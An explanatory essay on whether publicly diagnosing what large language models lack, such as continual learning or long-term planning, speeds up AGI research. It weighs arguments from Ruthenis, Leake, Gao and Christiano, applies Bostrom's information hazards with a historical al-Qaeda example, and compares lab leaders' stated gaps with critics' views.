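# Does naming what AI lacks help the people who build it?

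## What it means to name a missing ingredient, and two views of its effect

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it. After further training, they can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, called frontier laboratories, build the strongest models. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Many researchers doubt that language models will become AGI in their present form, because they think the models lack something, such as a lasting memory or the ability to learn on the job.

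In most sciences, a researcher who believed she had found such a gap would publish it. But some of the people who believe they have found one in AI also believe that AGI would be a catastrophe if it came soon. One of them is Thane Ruthenis, who published *A Bear Case* (2025) on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about the dangers of AI. He predicted that language models would level off as useful tools because they lack real agency and lose track of long chains of reasoning. He expected somebody to find a different approach eventually, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only a slight change to existing designs. He added that, by default, everyone would be dead within a year of that discovery. Someone with these beliefs would want the discovery to come late, but naming what is missing tells the people who might make it where to look.

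Staying silent about what language models cannot do, and why, also has drawbacks, because people need that knowledge to judge how soon AI will become dangerous, which safety techniques deserve work and what to tell policymakers. Ruthenis lists many questions about these limits, from whether a model can do a task at all to whether a known technique would fix its failure, and he concedes that the people trying to make AI more capable want the same answers. So the decision to publish depends largely on whether those people would do anything differently after reading the answers.

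### Four levels of detail

A *diagnosis* is a public claim that a particular missing ability or mechanism holds AI systems back. The *builders* are the researchers and engineers at frontier laboratories who would have to supply what is missing. Diagnoses vary widely in how much they give the builders to work with.

A user corrects a chatbot's mistake about how her company files its invoices. The next day, in a new conversation, the chatbot makes the same mistake. This is a *symptom*, a failure described without an explanation, and any user can report it.

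Someone then proposes that the chatbot lacks continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill after training without losing what it had. This names a *missing ability*, and it is already a theory that one could dispute, because the symptom would also go away if the chatbot kept a file of notes and read it before every conversation. In that case, all it lacked was a way to keep notes.

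At the level of *mechanism*, the critic explains why the ability is absent. A language model stores what it knows in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so Monday's conversation doesn't change them. Further training on the user's corrections could add the new knowledge, but it would also overwrite some of the old, because both are stored in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

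A *recipe* specifies what to change. One example is to leave the original weights alone, add a small set of new ones, and train only the new ones each night on the day's corrections, mixed with a fixed share of older text. This might work badly, but an engineer could start on it this afternoon, which nobody could do with only the words "continual learning".

Each level rules out alternatives that the previous one left open. A recipe is therefore much more useful than a symptom if it is right, but also much more likely to be wrong. Hardly anyone disputes how to handle the most specific claims; Ruthenis takes it as obvious that nobody should publish a detailed blueprint for AGI to win an argument. He is troubled by far vaguer statements, such as that long-term memory is what language models are missing, or that language models will not scale to AGI, which names no ingredient at all.

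### From an idea to a model

Turning a recipe into a released model takes a lot of work. Builders first train two small models on the same text with the same computing power, one with the proposed change and one without, and compare how well each predicts text it has not seen. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and fit a curve to the results. These scaling tests matter because an improvement in a small model can disappear in a large one, and the large run costs too much to use as a trial.

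Builders include a change in the large training run, called pre-training, only if it passes the tests, because this run can occupy many thousands of chips for months. In post-training, they train the model further on worked examples, on people's preferences between answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview with OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, the interviewer counts reasoning as a third source of gains beside pre-training and post-training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it learns to do so largely in post-training. A change that affects only post-training can be tried without repeating pre-training, the most expensive step, so some recipes cost much less to try than others.

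This work requires two scarce resources. One is *experimental compute*, the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing ideas rather than on training or serving a released model. The other is *execution*, meaning the code, data, debugging, tuning and scaling that turn a known idea into a working result.

Naming a missing ability is not enough to run even a small first experiment. Someone still has to think of a mechanism and a recipe. For continual learning, someone also has to devise a test, because the usual comparison of how well two finished models predict text does not show whether either could keep learning.

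Improvements can also come from many separate changes rather than one large idea that a critic could have named. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 changes, which touched almost every part of the program, from the rule that adjusts the weights to the precision of the arithmetic. But this was a contest in efficiency, with a fixed goal and an instant score. Developing an ability that no model yet has may well depend more on someone asking the right question.

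### The view that a diagnosis gives little help

Ruthenis calls this position extremist and sets it out in order to dispute it, but he presents the case for it fairly. On this view, the laboratories are enormously rich companies with world-class researchers, and their unpublished results are well ahead of the public ones. They have already thought of whatever an outsider thinks of, and have either tested it or put a team on it full-time. The outsider's theory is also probably wrong, and hardly anybody will read it.

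The same conclusion does not depend on the laboratories having thought of everything. Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) urged people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want them to have, to keep nearly all their ideas private. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote the most substantial reply. He sympathised with her caution but disagreed with her picture of research. He wrote that ideas that help a lot are hard to find, and that most papers in the field make no progress. Anyone who has a good idea, he argued, must then convince others, who already have their own favourite routes to AGI and are busy recruiting for them. Researchers have learned to ignore high-level ideas unless strong experimental evidence or a highly respected colleague supports them. In his view, they lack "the knowledge of which ideas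 are actually correct", and getting it requires experiments.

Gao, who writes on the forum as leogao, has remarked there that "simple ideas often require tremendous amounts of effort to make work". He has worked inside a laboratory, but specifically on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of the weights held at zero, so that a person could trace the few remaining connections. He is well placed to report how his colleagues treat an idea that somebody brings to them, but less well placed to report slower influences, since a researcher who takes up a topic because everyone has been talking about it may not remember why she did.

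A second commenter endorsed Gao's reply. (This may have been LawrenceC, an alignment researcher who took part in the discussion and whose profile lists METR, Redwood Research and UC Berkeley among his former affiliations, but no frontier laboratory.) The commenter argued that people outside the laboratories overrate the novelty of their insights because they cannot easily see where the frontier is, and that they go on overrating them if they are too frightened to test them. The commenter added that deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, is full of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless, such as much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which attach probabilities to the weights. Other techniques worked, but not for the reasons their inventors gave. These arguably include batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and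 Adam, a popular rule for adjusting weights.

These cases show that a recipe can succeed when the stated mechanism is wrong, and that an excellent account of the mechanism can lead to no useful recipe. A persuasive explanation of what AI lacks is therefore weak evidence about what to build. The same commenter did make an exception for recipes backed by evidence. In the commenter's view, somebody who finds a better way to set the weights at the start of training, or to get more work out of the chips, and who has checked it in small or medium-sized experiments, should think again before publishing.

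Another participant in the discussion of Leake's appeal estimated that more than ten times as many people work directly on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If the safety researchers are about as good at capabilities work as the people already doing it, moving all of them over would speed that work up by less than 10 per cent. Their passing remarks about what models lack should speed it up by much less.

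### The view that a diagnosis gives real help

The argument from numbers assumes that outsiders have the same sort of ideas as builders, only fewer of them, and Ruthenis denies this. People who oppose the race to AGI think the laboratories are making a mistake, so they must think they understand something about minds or machines that the builders, taken together, do not. If they are right, they should expect some of their ideas about how to make AI more capable to be better too, or at least different. This last step is shaky, because a person can see that a bridge is dangerous without knowing how to build a longer one. Still, critics who claim to understand AI better than its builders cannot reasonably claim that their understanding would be of no use to anybody.

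Ruthenis also answers people who justify publishing by saying their theories are probably wrong or will go unread. In that case, he says, they had no reason to publish. He argues that a speculation does good only if it is correct and people act on it, and that it could do harm under the same conditions. This proves a little less than it seems to, because a policymaker might act on an argument that every builder already knew. Ruthenis himself once posted a claim of this kind expecting barely anyone to see it, and it received about 400 points in readers' votes.

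Ruthenis bases his case mainly on how organisations behave. A large laboratory can fully pursue only so many lines of work. Both the laboratory and the research field around it develop a sense of which directions are promising and which are low in status, and specialists get tunnel vision. Ruthenis allows that laboratories know about these failings and try to correct them, but he does not think they succeed entirely. In the extreme case, language models are a dead end and the builders refuse to see it, so a convincing critic would do them a great service. But builders can be confident of the opposite. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that "there's not a wall here", and it is disputed whether such confidence is denial or good judgement.

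Under those conditions, public talk can matter even when builders learn nothing new from it. Ruthenis grants that builders have heard of every weakness a critic is likely to mention, but they have heard of dozens and cannot work on them all. He argues that if the AI researchers on Twitter settle on one weakness, such as "agency" or "continual learning", as the reason progress has stalled, some builders will give it more thought than they otherwise would. Each post has only a slight effect, but the effects add up. His evidence that the laboratories listen is thin, consisting of a report that OpenAI follows Twitter closely.

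Suppose a laboratory has thirty plausible accounts of what its models lack, but only enough people and chips to pursue five. If the right account is already third in the queue, public discussion of it changes nothing. If it is ninth, discussion might move it into the first five and save the time it would have spent waiting. If discussion favours a wrong account, that account takes one of the five places and slows the laboratory down. Ruthenis thinks discussion would tend to favour correct accounts, though he admits that fashion could skew it.

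He also suggests that a language model in 2027, able to hold a billion tokens (fragments of words) in its working memory, might search everything ever posted for good ideas that people had overlooked. It would then no longer be true that nobody reads such posts. But the search would also give the builders more untested ideas, and according to Gao they already have too many.

Gao and Ruthenis start from the same observation: there are many more ideas than anyone can test. Gao infers that one more idea is worth little. Ruthenis infers that whatever changes the order of testing is worth something. Both inferences are sound, but the two differ over whether a diagnosis gives any information about which idea is correct, or at least draws attention to the correct one more often than chance would. It also matters which input is the *binding constraint*, the one whose shortage limits progress so that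 more of anything else helps little. A better order of testing saves some experimental compute if that is the constraint, but it hardly matters if the constraint is execution on projects the laboratory has already chosen.

### What each view leads one to expect

The two views have different observable consequences. Some concern *uptake*, in which builders change what they work on because of something published. Others concern a *demonstration*, a working system that shows a direction produces results, whether or not its makers disclose the method.

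| Where to look | If diagnoses help little | If diagnoses help a good deal |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' accounts of their own work | They complain of compute, engineering and unclear results, and public diagnoses are old news to them | They recall neglecting a direction until outsiders pressed it |
| Measurements of research inputs | Extra ideas add little while experimental compute stays the same | At equal compute, progress depends heavily on which ideas researchers pick |
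| Experiments in which some solvers hear the key idea beforehand | These solvers do barely better than the others | These solvers do much better |
| Past diagnoses | Years pass between the diagnosis and the remedy, and cheaper compute or new evidence ends the wait | Work shifts soon after the diagnosis becomes prominent, and towards what it named |
| Demonstrations | Builders move when they see a working system, whatever critics wrote before | Builders move on the strength of the words |

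Dates alone are misleading evidence of uptake, because critics and builders use the same models and run into the same failures. A laboratory may start a project the month after a famous essay and owe the essay nothing. Showing uptake requires some evidence of what the builders would have done otherwise, such as a project that began before the essay appeared or a researcher who says what changed her mind. Uptake also isn't the same as progress. A laboratory that moves fifty people onto a mistaken diagnosis has responded to it, but the result is the kind of delay that some people may have hoped for.

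## What must be true for a published diagnosis to speed up the work

A published diagnosis speeds up AI research only if several conditions hold together. The diagnosis has to be correct, and builders must not already be acting on it. Some of them must then start to act because of this publication, rather than because of their own results or a colleague's suggestion. What it names must be the binding constraint, since supplying a missing ability gains little if the laboratory then has to wait for something else, such as chips. And the builders must reach the remedy sooner than they otherwise would have. Multiplying the four probabilities by the months gained gives the time that the publication saves on average:

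time saved = P(true) × P(neglected) × P(uptake) × P(binding) × months gained

"Neglected" means that builders are not already acting on the diagnosis, whether or not they have heard of it. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold, which matters because the conditions are related. Builders see their models fail every day, so they are more likely to have thought of a true explanation for the failures than a false one. If they neglect 60 per cent of all the diagnoses in circulation but only 30 per cent of the true ones, the probability of neglect to use is 0.3. Similarly, builders who neglect a true diagnosis have often considered it and found it unpromising, which makes them harder to persuade than people who never heard of it.

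The inputs in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Obscure forum post | Widely read essay |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Builders are not already acting on it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| They act because of this publication | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| It names the binding constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Months gained if all of this holds | 12 | 6 |
| Average time saved | about 5 hours | about 4 days |

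The five-hour saving is an average, because the post has roughly one chance in 1,700 of saving a year and otherwise saves nothing. The essay has about one chance in 44 of saving six months.

### Which factor matters most

Doubling any factor doubles the product, so the factors differ in importance only by how much they could plausibly change. The essay saves about 19 times as much as the post, and uptake alone accounts for a factor of 15. So for a writer whom hardly any builders read, the size and makeup of the audience matter far more than the quality of the theory.

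Once builders read the essay, uptake can't rise much further, so the result depends mainly on neglect and the months gained. If the laboratories already have a team on 95 out of every 100 true diagnoses, P(neglected) falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the time the essay saves falls from four days to ten hours. Someone who agrees with Ruthenis that the missing approach will probably not arrive until the 2030s might instead put the gain at 60 months rather than 6, which would raise the saving from four days to about six weeks. Two reasonable people can therefore accept the same formula and reach answers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

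### When the diagnosis is false

So far the formula counts only true diagnoses. To allow for the delay when builders take up a false one, one subtracts a second product:

time lost = P(false) × P(neglected) × P(uptake) × P(the diverted work was on the binding constraint) × months lost

Suppose the essay is false with probability 0.7 and the other three probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. If a mistaken diversion wastes one month, the average saving falls from about four days to two and a half. At 2.6 months the average saving is zero, and if the diversion lasts longer, the essay slows the field down on average.

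A mistaken diagnosis probably wastes more time the vaguer it is. A mistaken recipe should fail in the first small experiments and waste little time. A mistaken claim about a missing ability can occupy a team for much longer, because no single experiment refutes it and the team can blame each failure on the recipe it tried. Vague diagnoses might therefore speed up research less than their popularity suggests. This is little comfort to a writer who hopes for delay, since she presumably believes her own diagnosis, and a false one would also mislead policymakers.

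### Ideas that builders lack and ideas that they overlook

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, so the term does not cover false diagnoses. He named two kinds that even a rough idea can create. An *idea hazard* exists when a general idea creates a risk without a detailed specification. For example, the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* exists when drawing attention to something increases risk, even though people already know it or could look it up.

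The second kind arises because an adversary with countless ways of doing harm has to find out which would work best, and public worry about one of them narrows the search. Bostrom concludes that further discussion of a published idea can still do harm by making it more prominent. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because trying to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

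In Bostrom's terms, a diagnosis is an idea hazard if builders have never thought of it, and an attention hazard if they have thought of it but not pursued it. The common reply that the laboratories already know their models' weaknesses addresses only the first hazard. But Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious the harms are.

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a documented case of an attention hazard. After the American-led intervention in Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that, according to the seller, came from the office of the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One held an April 1999 message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. In CTC at West Point's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote Zawahiri as writing of such weapons that "we only became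 aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. He and Atif started a programme in May 1999.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. If Tenet is right, the group was responding more to a demonstration than to talk. Both may have influenced the group, but al-Zawahiri's message is a participant's own account, written at the time for a colleague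 and not for the public.

The programme's later history fits the formula's later factors. Al-Qaeda budgeted $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme. According to CTC at West Point, its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the group's laboratory when the intervention began in October 2001. Public worry had changed what al-Qaeda worked on, which is uptake in the full sense, but the group was still short of money, expertise and materials. The war cut the programme off, so nobody knows how far it would have got.

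### Knowledge that the user would have found anyway

Frontier laboratories are better able than al-Qaeda to act on a good idea, but they are also much more likely to have had it already. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. They argue that publication makes less difference if the user would have acquired the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, or if the user lacks the capacity to absorb and apply it. Publication therefore helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where users can exploit a result but could not have found it themselves.

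Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about misuse, not the speed of research, but the distinction applies here too. The leading laboratories may be too advanced to learn much from most diagnoses. A company somewhat behind them would learn more, because it has engineers who could act on a diagnosis but less experience of where the strongest models fail. In that case, publication would help the company catch up without directly advancing the frontier, although closer competition might push the leaders to hurry.

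They also set aside the excuse that someone else will publish the idea anyway, because they want a rule that suits the whole field, and a hundred researchers who each relied on that excuse would together publish everything. The excuse is legitimate for a single writer who wants to know what her own essay will change. If another person would make the same point in two months, her essay can save the builders two months at most. A forum deciding what its members should post ought to use the rule for the field.

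Chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is an idea that nobody could have withheld for long. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has written that people discovered it independently several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. If a commenter on the Alignment Forum is right that the AI safety company Conjecture kept quiet about the same technique for a month or two while other people found and published it, Conjecture gained almost nothing by its silence.

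The trick still spread slowly, and Christiano thinks this was because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick did not yet work very well. If so, ignorance of the idea was not what held people back before better models arrived. But anyone with access could try chain-of-thought prompting in a minute. People have far fewer chances to stumble on the remedy when a missing ability needs a new way of training, so an early hint about it might save more time.

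### The argument for near-total silence

Leake urges alignment researchers to keep almost everything private because she thinks their speed matters only if it lets them finish before somebody builds a superintelligence. She therefore judges a publication by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and thinks it almost never does. Her reasons are that the people trying to build superintelligence outnumber alignment researchers and have more money, and that any design for a safe system is only a few changes away from an unsafe one. She makes exceptions for some work, such as decision theory and research on what goals an AI should have.

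She applies the same test to ideas that are already public. She argues that if knowledge of an idea has spread 85 per cent of the way, people should avoid pushing it to 87. This extends Bostrom's attention hazard to any increase in attention, however small, and would rule out repeating even a well-known diagnosis.

The participant who estimated that moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10 per cent used the estimate to test Leake's conclusion. Publishing safety research must help capabilities even less. If withholding it halved the pace of safety research, doing so would cause more harm than publishing, judged by Leake's own standard of who gains relative to whom. The halving is only a supposition, but even a 10 per cent slowdown would be enough to make withholding the more harmful choice.

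This calculation treats ideas as roughly interchangeable. Another participant objected that a single safety result can matter far more than others, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. In this account, safety research produced the method, and OpenAI used it to turn an odd text predictor into a generally useful product. The first participant doubted that the method had made so much difference. Even if it did, it was a working method that had already produced results, which is far more than a diagnosis provides.

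Leake also expects alignment researchers to need outside ideas less than other people do, because she thinks people concerned about alignment tend to think more clearly. One long reply argued that alignment researchers need outside ideas more. A capabilities researcher can change a model, train it and see whether it predicts text better, but someone with a theory of how an AI might deceive its trainers has hardly any such test and relies on other people to find the mistakes. If that is right, secrecy does the most damage to the research Leake wants to protect.

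### Small effects and small audiences

Leake and Ruthenis both reply to the writer who says one more post can hardly matter that small effects add up. Under the formula, fifty obscure posts that name the same missing ability, each with the chances in the table, would save about five hours each, or 11 days in total. But once one post persuades the builders, the rest add nothing. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent, and the average saving is about seven days. All fifty are also right or wrong together, so repetition does not make the diagnosis true.

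The effect of each post may depend on the others. A researcher who dismissed each one separately might change her mind when everyone she respects seems to agree, and then the fiftieth post would have more effect than the first. Expert opinion often seems to shift this way. If so, adding up the posts' separate effects would understate the hazard of a fashionable diagnosis and overstate that of an isolated one.

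The formula makes Ruthenis's answer to writers who excuse a post as probably wrong more precise. If the benefits of a post also depend on its being true, P(true) multiplies both the good and the harm. A writer who halves her confidence halves both, leaving their ratio unchanged. Doubting a theory is therefore no reason to publish it.

A small audience is a better defence, but only if the safety researchers and officials who read the post are more likely to change their plans than the builders who read it. A memorandum to twenty officials could meet that condition, while a forum post with as many readers might not if laboratory staff are among them.

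The AI systems that Ruthenis imagines searching for overlooked ideas would weaken this defence. If they raised the chance of uptake from 0.02 to 0.1, the post in the table would save about 26 hours instead of five. But a system that can pick out one correct idea among thousands of bad ones must be a good judge of research, and could probably think of many such ideas itself. P(neglected) and the months gained would then fall as uptake rose. The danger is greatest in any period when AI systems can recognise a good idea, or test it with little effort, but could not have come up with it.

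### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that publishing information about what language models can and cannot do makes the world considerably safer, even though it may attract investment. He meant test results, descriptions of the models' strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements when the results are hard to report without them.

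His main argument was that policymakers and other scientists would learn much more from a clear public account of language models' limits than people who work with the models every day, who already have a good feel for them. He also thought that recent progress had come mostly from larger models and general gains in efficiency, neither of which requires a detailed picture of what the models get wrong. In his view, publication would speed up the work mainly by exciting investors. A diagnosis might well have the opposite effect on them, because it is bad news about present models. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

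He also questioned whether speeding up AI progress by a day now means losing that day for good. His example was language model agents, programs in which a model carries out a task through a series of steps. If companies neglect an easy improvement today, they will make it quickly once there is more money in it, and progress will then jump more suddenly. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, though he thought anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day was reasonable. A day when AI is already very powerful is also worth perhaps twice as much for safety work as a day now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study. On those figures, the half-day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

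This cannot be true of every kind of progress. As Christiano pointed out, speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. The argument is strongest for easy improvements that companies would otherwise rush to make later, and much weaker for a missing ingredient without which progress would have stalled. One critic replied that work on agents now would also teach people to build better ones later, when the underlying models were stronger. Another pointed out that the argument depends on the next big advance not being catastrophic. Christiano did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose.

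Many of his colleagues in AI safety seem to have shared his conclusion. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, planned to invite proposals for better ways to measure what language models can do. Before it did, one of its staff asked 47 experienced people whether the plan would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. A critic objected that the staff member was known to influence grants in the field and that the survey was not anonymous. Even so, 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

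### What silence costs

The harm done by silence is easy to underrate because nobody sees the research it prevents. One writer on the Alignment Forum suggested that debates about how soon AGI will come, and how hard it will be to align, are confused because they depend on detailed pictures of how AGI might work, which people are afraid to share. If people with better pictures are less likely to describe them, silence distorts the debate as well as shrinking it, because those who still speak freely have the least to reveal.

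Silence can also leave safety researchers unprepared. In 2023, programs that turned language models into simple agents surprised many of them. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument said that some people in the field had expected these programs, and worried that secrecy policies would lead to more such surprises because capabilities researchers would keep discussing the subject among themselves.

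Publishing a diagnosis does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea how to answer the survey, feared that testing models would create a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding once the tests revealed dangerous abilities. A diagnosis carries a similar risk, because an official who hears that language models lack something essential may conclude that there is plenty of time.

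Researchers have options between publishing an idea and keeping it secret. One of Leake's critics proposed that they discuss their work in small groups whose members trust one another, and consider the side effects before releasing it more widely, perhaps in stages. This would let a theorist find out whether her diagnosis survives criticism before any builder sees it. It would help policymakers less, because they have good reason to distrust a claim about the limits of AI that outside experts have not been able to criticize.

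## What people inside the laboratories say they lack

What builders say is evidence about two of the factors in the formula. If they already describe the weaknesses that critics describe, a diagnosis will rarely be news to them, though they may still neglect it. Their accounts of what is holding them up help show whether a missing idea is the binding constraint. Laboratory leaders discuss both subjects quite freely in public, but they are usually also raising money and recruiting staff, so their words are worth comparing with what they keep secret and what they pay for.

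### The weaknesses they name

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave much the same list of gaps at least five times. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, collects two of the lists. In January 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a long task into stages), and complained that models were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. By December he named continual learning and world models, which are a model's internal picture of how the physical world behaves.

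In January 2026 Demis Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. A month later in New Delhi, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as the gaps, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports a similar list from April.

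Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, said in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI agents were not intelligent enough, dealt poorly with anything besides text, could not operate a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. Fortune (2025) covered the interview that October. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling* that the most fundamental problem was that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they carry much less of what they learn over to new situations.

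Critics outside the laboratories make much the same complaints. Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, says that language models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses how unreliable they are on problems unlike those in their training. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for AI, thinks that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and that language models pick them up inefficiently. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks they lack what is central to how people and animals learn.

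| Weakness | Insiders, past or present | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| No continual learning or lasting memory | Hassabis (January 2025 to April 2026), Karpathy (October 2025) | LeCun |
| Poor reasoning or long-term planning | Hassabis (January 2025 to April 2026) | LeCun, Ruthenis (2025) |
| Weak grasp of the physical world | Hassabis (December 2025, January 2026) | LeCun |
| Learning that is too narrow or needs too much data | Sutskever (November 2025), Amodei (February 2026) | Chollet, Marcus, Sutton |
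| Inconsistency | Hassabis (January 2025 to April 2026) | Marcus |

A critic who says that AI lacks continual learning is telling Hassabis nothing new. But people who agree on AI's weaknesses can still disagree about what follows from them. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, and asks only whether they will need anything else.

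Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, is even less troubled. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, more than anyone reads. But he guessed that it probably doesn't matter, because a trained model learns very well from whatever text it is given. His one small long-term doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

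A builder can therefore know about a weakness, agree that it is real and leave it alone. Bostrom's attention hazard arises in this situation. If Sutton is right, telling Amodei about the puzzle would change nothing, but persuading him that it matters could change a great deal. Persuasion is harder, and it probably takes more than restating the weakness.

A list that stays the same also doesn't mean that builders are stuck. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had cut this to two or three years, as he said in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Part of his confidence came from progress with agents. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his forecasts can't be read purely as technical assessments.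 In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced that the research institute had tested six models on its staff's real work, including the two strongest on its own index, and that none met its standard for an employee.

### Sutskever's two interviews

Sutskever was still at OpenAI when he gave Patel his first interview, soon after ChatGPT appeared. He said that coming up with new ideas was a modest part of his work and that understanding results mattered more: why a network had done something unexpected, what could have gone wrong, which experiment to run next. He added that he also spent a lot of time on new ideas and disliked contrasting the two. One chapter of the transcript is headed "New ideas are overrated", but Sutskever did not say that. Elsewhere he called good ideas and insights the bottleneck that AI assistants might help with. He said hardware was not a limitation and he could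 try whatever he wanted.

His best example was the discovery behind modern AI, that a big neural network can do a great many things if it is trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust the weights. Both the network and the method already existed, and the breakthrough was seeing what they could do together. Hardly anyone had seen this, though everyone would later call it obvious. It is a very good example for Ruthenis of a field overlooking what it already had. But a working program, rather than words, ended the neglect. Karpathy, who was a student in Toronto near the group that did the work, told Patel that neural networks were a niche subject until AlexNet, a program that recognised images, turned everyone towards them.

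Sutskever guessed that deep learning would have arrived a year later if he, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Chips would have kept improving, he reasoned, making networks easier to train, and somebody would have noticed. He stressed that nobody can rerun history. If losing the pioneers would have delayed the field by a year, one outsider's essay should speed it up by less than that, at least where better computers make the remedy easier to find.

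By November 2025 he was complaining of a shortage of ideas. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research, now with very big computers. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone did the same thing and there were more companies than ideas. He saw some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but quoted a reply he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?"

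Sutskever argued that research needs ideas as well as the compute and engineering to carry them out, and that the shortage has shifted from compute to ideas. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to produce convincing results. Today a laboratory has far more compute than it needs to show that an idea works. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64, which he estimated might equal two current ones. He agreed that building the very best system takes much more compute.

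But these are the ideas that succeeded. Patel pointed out that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it as it continued to work at larger and larger sizes. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would find the next transformer among fifty candidates without its rivals' compute. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough, because the others spend much of theirs on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. This does not quite answer the question. A small experiment can be enough to show that the right idea works, but finding that idea among fifty takes fifty experiments, some of them large. Gao's complaint was about the difficulty of finding the right idea.

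Sutskever came closer to it when he described his own judgement. A correct idea can fail in an experiment because of a bug, and the researcher can't tell whether to keep debugging or give up. He said he keeps going because of a belief about how things must be, which he draws from simplicity, beauty and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. On this account, a convincing diagnosis might help a builder in a way that Gao's picture leaves out, by giving her a reason to persist when the data are discouraging, whether or not the diagnosis is true.

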